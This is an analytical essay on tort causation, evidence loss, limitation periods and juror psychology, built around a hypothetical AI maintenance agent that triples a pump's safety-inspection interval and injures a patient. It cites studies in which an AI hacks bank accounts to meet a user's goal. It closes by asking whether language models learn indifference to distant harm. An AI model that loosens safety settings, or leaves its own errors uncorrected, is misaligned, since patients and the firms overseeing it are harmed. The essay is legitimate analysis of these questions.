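Company A's pills injured about 50 of the 100 daughters. It pays each of the 100 half of her damages, which comes to the same total as paying those 50 in full. Each daughter still doesn't receive the last $100,000 of her damages. The dissent predicted that the companies in court would have to cover that gap too, but the same court confirmed in 1988 that each company owes only its own share.

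Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay a woman it had probably never harmed. For example, there is an 85 percent chance that Company C had nothing to do with any particular daughter's illness. Richardson also complained that the majority had not defined a substantial share, and that these plaintiffs could choose among rich companies while ordinary accident victims have to hope the one person who hurt them can pay.

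The majority replied that careless companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent plaintiff. Although they did not blame the companies for the missing records, they said that selling a drug whose effects take years to appear had "played a significant role in creating the unavailability of proof". On this reasoning, a defendant whose conduct causes delayed harm has less right to complain that the delay left gaps in the evidence.

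English judges met a similar problem with mesothelioma. The first malignant cell typically develops at least 30 years after exposure to asbestos, and it typically takes at least another five before doctors can diagnose the disease. Many victims had worked for several careless employers. Scientists could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease, so a claim against any one employer failed the "but for" test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the House of Lords made an exception, under which an employer is liable if its breach of duty materially increased the risk of the disease, even if nobody can show that its asbestos caused it.

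In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable for the whole of Enid Costello's illness, even though her work had added only 18 percent to the asbestos she would have breathed from the ordinary air. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the chance that her job caused the illness was about 15 percent (18/118). The employer argued that it should not be liable unless it had at least doubled her risk, but the court rejected that argument.

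### Whether these rules fit many similar agents

The patient in the pump case needs neither rule if the shared file's history shows which agent changed the interval. The patient may need one if that history is gone and three maintenance firms all carelessly let their agents edit the file without review.

*Summers v. Tice* would fit these facts if the patient could sue all three firms. *Fairchild* would also fit fairly well, since each firm's carelessness increased the risk of a bad edit, but an English court might refuse to extend it. Lord Bingham framed the question there around a worker whom two employers had exposed to asbestos at different times. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords judges recalled that the House had narrowly rejected an attempt to apply similar reasoning to all medical negligence.

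*Fairchild* also concerned a fact that nobody could have known, whereas the firms could have recorded who edited the file. A judge might prefer to rely on the existing principle that courts view a claimant's evidence generously when records are missing.

If a court extended *Fairchild* to agents, the patient might have to collect from each firm separately, because *Barker* limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that result a few months later, but only for mesothelioma.

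Market-share liability is harder to apply because it depends on the products being interchangeable, as DES pills were because they all had the same formula. Copies of an AI model start out identical, but they stop being interchangeable once one firm tells its agent to cut costs and another tells its agent to follow the pump manual. If all the agents ran on the same model, the patient would at least know who the developer was and would need help identifying only the deployer.

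If the agents ran on different developers' models, a court would have to allow for how often each model fails. Suppose developer A's agents do 60 percent of this kind of work and loosen a safety setting in 2 of every 10,000 tasks, while developer B's agents do the other 40 percent and loosen one in 12 of every 10,000. Out of 10,000 tasks, A's agents would do 6,000 and loosen a setting in 1.2 of them on average, while B's would do 4,000 and loosen one in 4.8. The fair shares are therefore 20 percent for A and 80 percent for B. If the court used market share alone, A would pay 60 percent and would gain little by making its agents safer than B's.

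This calculation depends on failure rates for the versions running when the edit took place. Those rates are available only if someone measured them at the time or kept the old models to test later.

### Logs, old models and reruns

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The Act does not require companies to keep the records for that long. Under Article 19, a system's provider must keep the logs it controls for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same six-month minimum, according to the compliance guide *Record keeping*.

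These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as medical devices. The pump agent may fall into neither group, because it works in an office and is not part of a medical device, although it affected one. The firm may therefore have no duty under the Act to keep a log of the edit.

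Even where the Act applies, its six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for an agent that schedules inspections 18 months apart. The firm could delete the log before the first inspection under the new interval was due. A regulator could reasonably say that the "appropriate" period for such an agent is much longer, but the firm would have to work this out for itself.

The patient needs more than a log. To rerun the agent, as the UK taskforce suggests, experts would need the old model and files, along with the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. The developer would hold the model and the deployer most of the rest, and losing either part could spoil the test. Developers regularly replace their models, and a newer version may be a poor substitute. If the developer has since trained its agents to leave safety settings alone, tests on the new version would make the old one look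 safer than it was.

This loss of evidence is easier to prevent than the one in the asbestos cases. No employer in the 1960s could have recorded which fibre would start a cancer, but a developer can store a copy of a retired model and a firm can store a file. Courts therefore have good reason to hold missing evidence against the company that discarded it, at least if the company should have expected delayed harm. Keeping logs for the legal minimum period shows that the company obeyed the Act, but does not show that it took reasonable care.

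The EU Directive on defective products helps only partly, because its disclosure rule is limited to evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the developer deleted its records long ago, the patient would probably have to rely on the Directive's presumption for technically complex cases.

### Deadlines for bringing a claim

Every legal system sets deadlines for suing. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes asked what could justify taking away a person's rights merely because time had passed, a loss he called "a pure evil as far as it goes". A century later, Ochoa and Wistrich (1997) opened their study of these deadlines with his question and thought that nobody had answered it satisfactorily.

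A limitation period is the time a person has to start a claim. It often begins with the injury. Under a discovery rule, it begins only when the injured person knows certain facts or should have known them. A long-stop is a fixed period after which nobody can sue, whether or not they knew they had a claim.

The European Union's Directive on defective products combines a discovery rule with a long-stop. Injured people have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company liable for it. But their right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, unless they have already sued by then.

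Suppose the pump case takes place in an EU country on these dates.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 February 2027 | The developer puts the agent on the market |
| 15 February 2027 | The pump passes its last inspection |
| 1 March 2027 | The agent changes the interval from 6 months to 18 |
| 8 March 2027 | The technician approves the schedule that the second company's software produced |
| 15 August 2027 | An inspection would have taken place under the old interval |
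| 1 September 2027 | A firm that keeps logs for six months deletes its record of the edit |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's log-keeping duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 15 February 2028 | A second inspection would have taken place under the old interval |
| 1 May 2028 | The pump fails and injures the patient |
| 1 November 2028 | The patient learns about the edit and who developed the agent |
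| 1 November 2031 | The three-year limitation period ends |
| 1 February 2037 | The ten-year long-stop ends |

The deadlines give the patient plenty of time, but the log disappears eight months before the injury and more than four years before the limitation period ends. The patient could have a right to sue for years with no way to prove the claim.

The discovery rule is especially useful in long causal chains, because the patient may know about the injury at once but not learn for years that an agent was involved. English law has a similar rule for negligence. Under the Limitation Act 1980, people usually have three years to sue for a personal injury, counted from the injury or from when they later learned the key facts, including who the defendant is. No long-stop applies to these claims.

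The European long-stop can be harsh when the harm is slow to arrive. Suppose the same agent had set a 12-year replacement date for a valve, and the valve burst and injured somebody in 2038. The right to compensation under the Directive would have ended in 2037, a year before the injury. The New Hampshire judges refused to accept such a result in 1941, when they quoted an earlier warning that a claim "might be barred before liability arose". The injured person could still sue for negligence if national law allowed it.

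The Directive extends the long-stop to 25 years if the injured person could not sue in time because of the "latency of a personal injury". The European Parliament's summary describes these as cases in which symptoms are slow to emerge. If the pump had given the patient slightly too much of a drug and the resulting organ damage had taken 15 years to show, the extension should apply. The extension does not seem to cover the valve, because only the mistake was latent and the injury was obvious as soon as it occurred.

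A software update can restart the ten-year period only if it is a substantial modification. Product safety rules may define that term. If they don't, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change the hazard or increase the risk. A patch that stopped agents from loosening safety settings would not qualify, because it would make them safer. A new version that could edit customers' files unattended for the first time might qualify. Even so, an upgrade in June 2027 would not help the pump patient, because the old version had already made the edit.

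Updates have a larger effect on whether the developer is liable in the first place. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the product was still within its control and the defect came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. The ability to supply updates counts as control. While that control lasts, the developer also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect was undiscoverable at launch if scientific knowledge later made it discoverable.

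### Time to find and repair the mistake

Delay can be unfair to defendants as well as patients. The maintenance firm may have seen a bulletin from the pump's manufacturer that seemed to support a longer interval, and since lost it. The employee who set up the agent may have left. After nine more years of published failures, a court in 2036 would also struggle to judge a 2027 agent by what people reasonably expected in 2027. Companies and their insurers need to know at some point that an old product will cost them nothing more. A long-stop gives them that certainty, which no rule about evidence can.

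However, delay also gives companies time to prevent the harm. If an agent opens the wrong valve and injures somebody a second later, nobody can step in. The pump injury took fourteen months, and if anyone had restored the old inspection interval during the first eleven months, the second inspection would have taken place.

Suppose, for illustration, that a monthly search of the agent's edits has a 30 percent chance of catching a change like this one. The chance that eleven searches all miss it is then only about 2 percent (0.7^11 ≈ 0.02). The real figure would be higher, because a reviewer who overlooks an edit once may overlook it again for the same reason. Still, a firm that never searched has less excuse after eleven months than after one.

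American law has a rule that could support a duty to look. Under section 321 of the second Restatement, someone who acts and later realizes, or should realize, that the act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The rule applies even if the original act was careful. This would help the patient if the firm had tested and supervised its agent properly but had still missed the edit. The patient could then base a claim on the firm's months-long failure to correct the edit, so the edit's age would matter much less.

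The duty would have to cover agents' past actions as well as their future behavior. If the developer discovers in July 2027 that its agents sometimes loosen safety settings, it can fix the model within days, but the 18 would remain in the shared file. Someone would still have to find the old edits, correct them and tell the people who relied on them.

No single company could do all of this. The developer is the most likely to notice the pattern, because it can compare reports from thousands of customers. The California judges similarly thought that drug companies were in the best position to discover defects and warn of them. But the maintenance firm has the log and can change the file, and the second company may be the only one that knows which hospitals received the schedule. A workable duty would therefore require the developer to warn its customers, the firm to search its agent's past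 edits, and the second company to pass on the correction.

The AI Act contains parts of such a system for high-risk uses. Providers must monitor their products after sale, take corrective action and report serious incidents. Deployers must report serious incidents first to the provider and then to others, including the authorities. But these duties mainly concern the AI system, and an agent's edit can remain dangerous after the agent has been repaired or switched off.

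One objection is that a continuing duty has no obvious end. A firm's agents may make millions of small changes, and nobody can keep checking all of them forever. The duty could also encourage firms to keep fewer logs, since they would have to search those logs for old mistakes. Both problems are smaller if the duty covers only changes to safety settings and lasts only as long as each change remains in effect. The firm would have to keep its record of the pump edit until somebody replaced the 18-month interval, and for some time afterwards in case the missed inspections had already done damage. Each record could be a single line with the old value, the new value, the date and the version of the model that made the change.

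## Whether people judge distant harm too leniently

The legal rules on delay and intervening acts leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, which in American injury cases is often a jury. If jurors are too lenient toward people whose acts are causally distant from a harm, the pump patient could lose a case that the rules allow the patient to win. Psychologists have looked for this tendency since at least the 1980s. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a short story about an accident or a crime and rate how much each character caused the harm or deserves blame for it. The researchers vary the causal distance between an act and the harm by adding steps, time or other people, and compare the ratings.

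The results conflict, partly because distance usually changes along with other factors. A longer causal chain is usually less likely to occur, and the person who starts it usually knows less about where it will end.

### Longer chains and milder judgments

Johnson and Drobny's *Proximity Biases in the Attribution of Civil Liability* (1985) is an early study of this question. According to Frenga, Schweitzer and McCrea's *Reversal of Fortune* (2015), the early experiments showed a causal proximity bias, in which people judged a careless defendant more blameworthy when fewer steps lay between the carelessness and the injury. In the pump case, such a bias would help the maintenance firm and help the developer even more.

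Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann ran three experiments with a total of 1,302 people for *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* (2021). They varied the number of steps between an action and its outcome, and how reliably each step led to the next. Longer chains and weaker links both led to milder moral judgments, mainly because they made the outcome less foreseeable. But the effect of distance was small once the researchers controlled for factors that earlier studies had not separated from it. Knowledge that the links existed changed people's judgments substantially.

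The two published a fuller account, *How causal structure, causal strength, and foreseeability affect moral judgments*, in the journal *Cognition* in 2022. Engelmann (2022) explains the milder judgments in a doctoral thesis, *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*. People can see a chain as a weaker connection than a direct cause. They then think the person at the start was less able to foresee the harm, and so judge that person more mildly.

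A juror who reasoned this way would care more about what the maintenance firm knew of the steps after the edit than about how many there were. If the firm knew that other companies copied the shared file into their own schedules, most of the juror's leniency toward it should disappear. The juror would stay more lenient toward the developer, which knew nothing about the file.

### What five links do to the odds

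Probability justifies some of this leniency. If five things must happen before a careless act hurts anyone, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the one before it has, the chance of harm is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

| Links at 80 percent each | Chance of harm | Injuries expected from 300 such acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 240 |
| 2 | 64% | 192 |
| 3 | 51% | 154 |
| 4 | 41% | 123 |
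| 5 | 33% | 98 |

Starting the five-link chain creates about two fifths of the risk of an act one link from the harm, so it makes sense to call it less careless, if everything else is equal. If the injury would cost $1 million, the expected harm is $800,000 for the closer act and about $328,000 for the more distant one, which justifies less spending on prevention. Either figure would still justify a permission check costing a few hundred dollars, so skipping the check would be careless in both cases.

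Starting the five-link chain carries the same risk as a direct act with a 33 percent chance of causing the same injury. If both people know the odds, they also foresee the risk equally well. Anyone who still judges the person who started the chain more mildly is giving the injury less weight merely because it came about indirectly. The risk standard does not support this indifference to distant harm, nor does it support giving an injury less weight because it happens later. A firm can reasonably give less weight to money it will owe next year because it can invest the money in the meantime, but a patient's injury is just as severe if it happens fourteen months after the edit.

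Engelmann and Waldmann found that people judged distant harms more leniently mainly because they thought those harms were harder to foresee. Most of this leniency therefore looks like reasoning about risk, and only the small remainder might be indifference. But people can also misjudge risk by underestimating how likely a causal chain is to lead to harm.

People can underestimate the chance of a distant harm by treating connected steps as independent. Suppose five reviewers each approve 80 percent of the odd entries they see. If they decide independently, an odd entry has a 33 percent chance of getting past all five. But they may all approve any entry from an official-looking file and reject the rest. If 80 percent of odd entries come from such files, the first approval makes the other four certain, and the chance stays at 80 percent. Some steps lengthen the chain without making the harm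 any less likely, as in the pump case, where the second company's software copied whatever was in the file.

Another mistake is to consider one act at a time when the defendant is responsible for many. If each edit has a 33 percent chance of hurting someone, ten separate edits have about a 98 percent chance of hurting at least one person. A maintenance firm may make only one such edit, but a developer with thousands of customers should expect several, so it can hardly rely on the odds for a single causal chain.

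People may also be lenient because a harm depended on circumstances outside the action, rather than because they judged it improbable or were indifferent to it. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) examines this kind of dependence. In its first experiment, 102 people watched an animated player throw a dart that earned one, two or three dice, depending on where it landed. The player won if the dice added up to six or more, which happens about 17 percent of the time with one die, 72 percent with two and 95 percent with three. People held the player more responsible when the throw had earned more dice.

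That could simply reflect the better odds, so the later experiments held the odds constant. The paper illustrates this with two drugs. One cures 60 percent of patients whatever their background condition. The other cures everyone with one condition and 20 percent of those with another. If the two conditions are equally common, both drugs cure 60 percent overall, but the first is more robust because its success depends less on which condition the patient happens to have. People still assigned more responsibility when the link between the action and its result was robust.

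An edit that would have hurt someone at almost any hospital is robust in this sense, while one that did harm only because a particular technician was on duty is not, even if the overall odds of harm were the same. A juror may feel that the second injury was partly bad luck. That reaction is hard to call a mistake, since a person has less control over a result that depends on many other things, but it reduces a defendant's blame because of circumstances the defendant did nothing to arrange.

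### The man who gives the order and the man who carries it out

The experiments on foreseeability don't include other people acting between the cause and the harm, which matters in the pump case. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, asked 90 people in Britain about a crime in which Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica, Ben does so, and she dies of her injuries. These are the average ratings out of 100 when people could give each man any score.

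| | Adam, who gave the order | Ben, who carried it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused the death | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| Deserves blame | 83.4 | 91.0 |
| Deserves punishment | 79.9 | 87.7 |

People judged the more distant man slightly less harshly on every measure. Criminal law in the United States and Britain, by contrast, generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the killer.

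The researchers then tested a longer causal chain with 99 new people. Some of them got a version in which Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall downstairs. In this version, both men got lower ratings for causing the death and for deserving punishment, but the drop in blame was not statistically significant. The difference between the two men was no longer significant either. All the average ratings stayed above 75, so people still connected both men strongly to the death despite the extra step.

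In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment, with three stories and 256 people, and got a more modest result. The longer chain again lowered ratings for cause and punishment, but it accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation left unexplained by other factors. Even in the longer version, the person who carried out the order got the higher ratings. In a further study of 384 people, the stories stated what each character had intended, and distance no longer had a significant effect on ratings for cause, blame or punishment, though it still made the harm seem less foreseeable. According to the abstract, distance also lowered blame, but neither study found a significant effect on blame.

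Intentions mattered more. In a study of 136 people, when Adam had only wanted Ben to rough Veronica up, participants gave Adam an average rating of 80.3 for causing her death and Ben 95.4. When Adam had wanted her dead, the ratings were closer, at 88.9 for Adam and 91.8 for Ben. This finding works against the pump patient, because nobody at the maintenance firm wanted anyone hurt. A juror who knows that may be more willing to hold the firm less responsible because other people acted in between.

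The ratings also do not follow the "but for" test. In the study of 384 people, participants put the chance that the victim would have died anyway at 15 percent without the person who gave the order and 23 percent without the person who carried it out. They thought it fairly likely that the person who gave the order would have found somebody else to carry it out. They therefore saw the person who gave the order as more necessary to the death, but still rated the other as more of a cause. Cheung and colleagues suggest that physical force may explain this. If so, the technician in the pump case should attract less of the extra responsibility than Ben did, because approving a schedule involves no force.

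### Distance that adds blame

Frenga and colleagues expected that extra steps in a causal chain could sometimes count against a defendant. Each step is another chance to put things right, so a defendant who lets several chances pass may look worse than one who had no time to react. In three studies with 338 people, they found it fairly easy to reverse the proximity bias in this way, but "surprisingly difficult" to obtain the original bias.

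This matters a good deal in the pump case, where the firm had months to find the edit and change the interval back. But it applies only to a defendant who could still do something. The firm could open the shared file at any time, while the developer may have had no access to it.

Other researchers found that people give more weight to the first cause than to the last. In *Relative importance of prior and immediate events*, 170 undergraduates compared the team members who began solving a problem with those who finished it, and another 206 rated the causes of four life events. Both groups judged the earlier causes more important. The second experiment also separated order in the causal chain from order in time, and only the causal order produced the effect. Johnson, Ogawa and colleagues (1989), in *Causal primacy and comparative fault*, applied the same idea to law, where a preference for first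 causes would matter most when jurors divide fault by percentages. In the pump case, this preference would raise the maintenance firm's share and lower the technician's.

The evidence on chains that spread is more recent. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) reports four experiments in which 1,777 people traced harm back through a series of human actions and blamed the person who started it, to the second degree of separation. They blamed that person more when the chain branched and the consequences became more severe. Chains that pass through a shared file can easily branch this way. If twenty companies, rather than one, had copied the 18-month interval, a juror might hold the maintenance firm more responsible, although no patient would be any closer to the edit.

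When people act in sequence, others seem to judge them more by what they chose than by their place in the order. In an experiment in *Blame and praise Responsibility attribution patterns in decision chains* (2024), five voters decided one after another how to distribute money, and the recipients could then reward or punish each voter. The recipients did so mostly according to how each person had voted and how pivotal the votes were.

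Physical distance seems to matter even less. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (2013), Nagel and Waldmann tested whether people feel less obliged to help a stranger who is far away. A nearby stranger is often also easier to help, visibly in trouble, and a member of the same group. In five experiments that separated these factors from distance, distance alone had no effect. The experiments studied failing to help, which differs from causing harm. Still, an AI agent's edit can affect a hospital on another continent as easily as one next door, and these results suggest that people may not excuse the harm because of distance alone.

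These findings are more consistent than they seem. People judge a defendant more leniently when an extra step in the causal chain suggests that the defendant could not have foreseen the harm, and more harshly when it suggests that the defendant had another chance to stop it. A story can easily suggest either, which may be why researchers have had trouble reproducing the original bias.

The effect of delay is harder to separate from other factors. Veronica's fall added both time and an event to the story, so either could have lowered the ratings. An experiment could isolate delay by giving two groups the same story, with the same steps and the same odds, and changing only the dates.

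### When the actor in between is an AI

In most of these experiments, every character was human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people in Britain and the United States about a user who asks an AI to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. This resembles the pump case because a person sets a harmless goal and the AI chooses a harmful way to reach it.

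People put more responsibility on the AI than on the user. The AI averaged 80.4 out of 100 for causing the losses, compared with 42.2 for the user. For blame, the averages were 78.4 and 45. When people explained their answers, they mentioned what the AI had intended or could foresee more often than the rule it had broken.

The second study had about 160 participants and varied how much the AI decided for itself.

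| What the AI decided | AI as cause | User as cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: the user ordered it to hack the accounts | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The method | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 |

In the first row, the user was further from the harm than the AI and still got the higher rating. Like the AI, Ben did what he was told, but people rated him above the man who had instructed him. Carro and Lagnado think the difference is that a human can refuse an order, while an AI that is merely carrying out instructions may seem to have little choice. Distance therefore lowers the rating of the person at the start mainly when whoever acts next seems free to do something else. This is close to Hart and Honoré's view that the search for a cause stops at a free and deliberate act, except that people here seem willing to stop at the act of a machine.

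Once the AI had chosen the method, whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. People still held humans to a higher standard than machines. A third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. People consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both had performed the same action.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. People judged the developer highly causal, although it was the furthest from the losses. Adding it lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. These results are hard to explain as a bias against distant causes. They suggest that jurors who hear about both the developer and the maintenance firm may shift some of the responsibility from the firm to the company that built the agent.

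McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found a similar shift in blame in cases involving vehicles and soldiers. People blamed a driver more than the user of a self-driving car that caused the same harm. When the humans in the stories were less involved, or did not know about the programming that led to the harm, people shifted blame to other parties.

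California's section 1714.46 stops a company from blaming its agent in court, but a juror who privately feels that the agent did most of the harm may still give the maintenance firm a smaller percentage of the fault. The rest would then fall on the technician's employer, the second company or nobody.

### Norms and the ordinary idea of a cause

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what proximate cause is supposed to be. If it is a technical legal concept, jurors' instincts can only interfere with applying it, but if it is the ordinary idea of a cause, their instincts are part of the legal test. Although English judges usually decide injury claims without a jury, *Stapley v Gypsum Mines*, a 1953 decision quoted by Cheung and colleagues, requires them to decide causation "as a properly instructed and reasonable jury would decide it".

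*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) defends an unusual form of the ordinary idea. Formalists held that proximate cause is a fact about the world. Legal realists answered that it is a moral verdict, and that judges first decide who should pay and then call that person the cause. Knobe and Shapiro argue that the judgment about causation comes between two moral judgments. People first decide whether the defendant's act was wrong, which affects whether they see it as the cause of the harm, and that in turn affects whether they think the defendant should be liable.

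Knobe and Shapiro begin with the New York shopkeeper who sold Richard Kevans an air rifle. Judge Sherman held the shopkeeper liable under Joseph Beale's "come to rest" test, but Beale had applied the test the other way in almost the same situation. He thought that once an adult had taken charge of an explosive, the original wrongdoer was no longer the cause of what a child later did with it, and Richard's mother had taken charge of the gun. Knobe and Shapiro conclude that Sherman can't really have reasoned from the test, and that the sale looked like the cause because it was reprehensible. On this account, six months' delay and several other people's acts did little to protect the shopkeeper because he had so clearly done wrong.

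The same idea explains why a later wrong can protect an earlier wrongdoer from blame. When an outcome needs two people's acts and one of them breaks a norm, people see the other person as less of a cause. Kominsky and colleagues called this effect *Causal Superseding* in a 2015 paper. It also occurs where morality plays no part. In one experiment, which Grinfeld and colleagues describe, Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than a set number. Both happen, and Alex wins. People readily say that Alex won because of the coin if the dice only had to beat 2, which has a 35 in 36 chance. They are less inclined to say so if the dice had to beat 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance, though the coin was just as necessary.

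The explanation is that people imagine what would normally have happened. A dice total above 2 is normal, so heads was practically enough to win, but heads would usually have achieved nothing when the player also needed a double six. If technicians routinely approve whatever appears in a schedule, the edit was practically enough to cause the missed inspections and should look like the cause of the injury. If almost any technician would have stopped an 18-month interval, the approval was the abnormal event and would make the edit look like less of a cause. It would therefore help the patient to show how rarely technicians query odd entries. The hazard rule in section 449 of the second Restatement makes much the same evidence relevant.

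The rule that a careless driver is liable for a doctor's later mistakes is harder for this theory to explain, because the doctor has also broken a norm. Knobe and Shapiro's model can accommodate the rule if an ordinary medical mistake counts as normal because it is common. But the mistake is still abnormal in the sense that it breaks a norm, so the theory needs a way to determine which sense takes priority.

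Another, more basic objection is that ordinary causal judgment may be too easily misled for courts to rely on. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) starts with a collision on a footpath. A cat startles Lauren, who steps in front of Mark on his rollerblades. Most people say the cat caused the collision, but if a rule bans rollerblading on the path, most say Mark did. That seems reasonable, because there would have been no collision if he had obeyed the rule.

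In five experiments with 2,688 people, Güver and Kneer then tested rules that had nothing to do with the harm. Some were sensible, such as a rule requiring skaters to wear helmets, which does not protect pedestrians. Others were silly, such as a rule against skating in a grey shirt. People still rated someone who broke these rules as more of a cause of the harm. Differences in what the rule-breaker knew, wanted or could have foreseen did not explain the effect. Güver and Kneer think that people feel an urge to blame a rule-breaker and then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it.

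This weakens the case for leaving causation to instinct. Knobe and Shapiro could still be right about how courts behave, since judges and jurors could share the bias. The risk standard would exclude the grey shirt, because colliding with pedestrians is not a risk of wearing grey.

### What jurors might do with the pump case

Jurors also know that the harm happened, which tends to make them harsher. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) discusses a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, in which people considered whether a city should pay for bridge tenders in a scenario much like the Buffalo River flood. Some people were asked to decide in advance, and others were told that a flood had already happened. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of the second group thought the city had been negligent not to pay it. Instructions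 warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

Hindsight could therefore cancel some of the leniency that a long chain brings. An injury seems like the obvious result of a tripled interval to someone who knows that the pump failed. But the two errors do not reliably produce a fair result, because hindsight may affect the maintenance firm, the second company and the technician alike, while distance mostly helps the firm and the developer. The jury could then be too harsh on the technician and about right on the firm, for reasons unrelated to what either of them did.

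Evidence of unrelated rule-breaking is easier to deal with, because a judge has a good reason to exclude it. If the maintenance firm had been running its agent on an unlicensed copy of some office program, the patient's lawyer might want to tell the jury. Güver and Kneer's results suggest that the jury would then see the edit as more of a cause of the injury, even though the licence did not affect the pump.

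An expert could also help by showing jurors how often the agent lengthens safety intervals and how often technicians approve the changes. The leniency that Engelmann and Waldmann found comes largely from an impression that the causal chain is weak, and with these figures jurors would not have to rely on an impression. A judge could ask jurors to decide what the firm should have expected on the day of the edit before they consider how the injury happened. This may not help much, given how little the warnings about hindsight achieved.

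Actual jurors may behave differently from the volunteers, most of whom answered alone after reading a few paragraphs. Jurors hear days of evidence, receive instructions on the law and have to persuade one another.

Jurors also hear each lawyer tell the story in as much detail as suits the client. If the firm's lawyer takes them through every step and each of the fourteen months, the injury might seem harder to foresee. But the detail might also backfire in the way Frenga and colleagues describe, because it would show that in all those months nobody at the firm checked what the agent had done.

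## Whether AI models inherit human indifference to distant consequences

In the pump case, the agent made the first decision that affected the patient's safety. An agent that gave the possible injury its full weight would have kept the inspection interval unchanged, but one that gave little weight to a harm several steps and fourteen months away might have accepted the risk for a small saving. The language models that AI agents run on learn largely from people, so they may have learned people's leniency toward distant harm.

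A model that was lenient only because long causal chains make harm less likely and harder to foresee would be estimating risk sensibly. The worry is that a model might care less about an injury merely because it comes late or through other people, even when it is just as likely and foreseeable.

### How a model could learn it

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models therefore tend to repeat the most frequent patterns of word use. If news reports and novels mostly blame whoever stood closest to a harm, a model will learn to do the same. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that language models share people's bias toward blaming driverless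 cars, though models could have picked this up later in training.

At that later stage, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The raters bring their own moral instincts to the task. They also usually judge an answer soon after the model produces it, so they cannot mark it down for an injury that has not happened yet. A rater looking at the maintenance agent's work on the day of the edit might have seen only a lower bill and a tidy file.

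Training of this kind can also produce biases stronger than people's own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied omission bias, a preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study that compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people. Their advice also depended on whether the question was worded so that acting meant answering yes or no, while people's answers showed no such effect. According to PsyPost, both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

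The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The comparison pointed to chatbot training as the likely source of both biases. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of lay people and of the researchers who build models "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

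Omission bias, which is different from indifference to distance, would have protected the pump patient before the edit, because doing nothing meant leaving the interval at 6 months. After the edit, someone had to restore the old interval or warn the second company, and an agent with a strong omission bias might have noticed its mistake and left it uncorrected.

### A written rule about harm through other people

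Models can also learn from written principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new set, *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Askell and Carlsmith treat direct harms as generally worse than "facilitated harms that occur via the free actions of a third party". In their example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to somebody who then breaks into a house, even if both did wrong.

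The document also lists considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm should get. They include the harm's probability, severity and breadth, whether Claude's action makes any difference to it, and whether Claude is its proximate cause, but they don't include how long the harm would take to occur.

The rule resembles Hart and Honoré's view of when a causal chain breaks. It is also practical, because a model that treated every misuse of its answers as its own wrongdoing could hardly teach chemistry or explain how locks work. Most people who take a lockpicking class never commit a burglary, so the low odds of misuse alone justify much of the leniency.

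But the odds are already a separate item on the list, so the rule must add something beyond them. Suppose a model could either cause a $10,000 loss itself or give advice that was equally certain to make someone else cause it. The victim loses $10,000 either way, but the first is still worse under the rule, presumably because in the second case another person chose to do the harm and is responsible for that choice.

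This is a good reason for leniency when the other person understood what they were doing, but not when the intermediate step is software, an uninformed person or the passage of time. The rule is defensible as written, but it would become a bias if a model applied it to every indirect harm.

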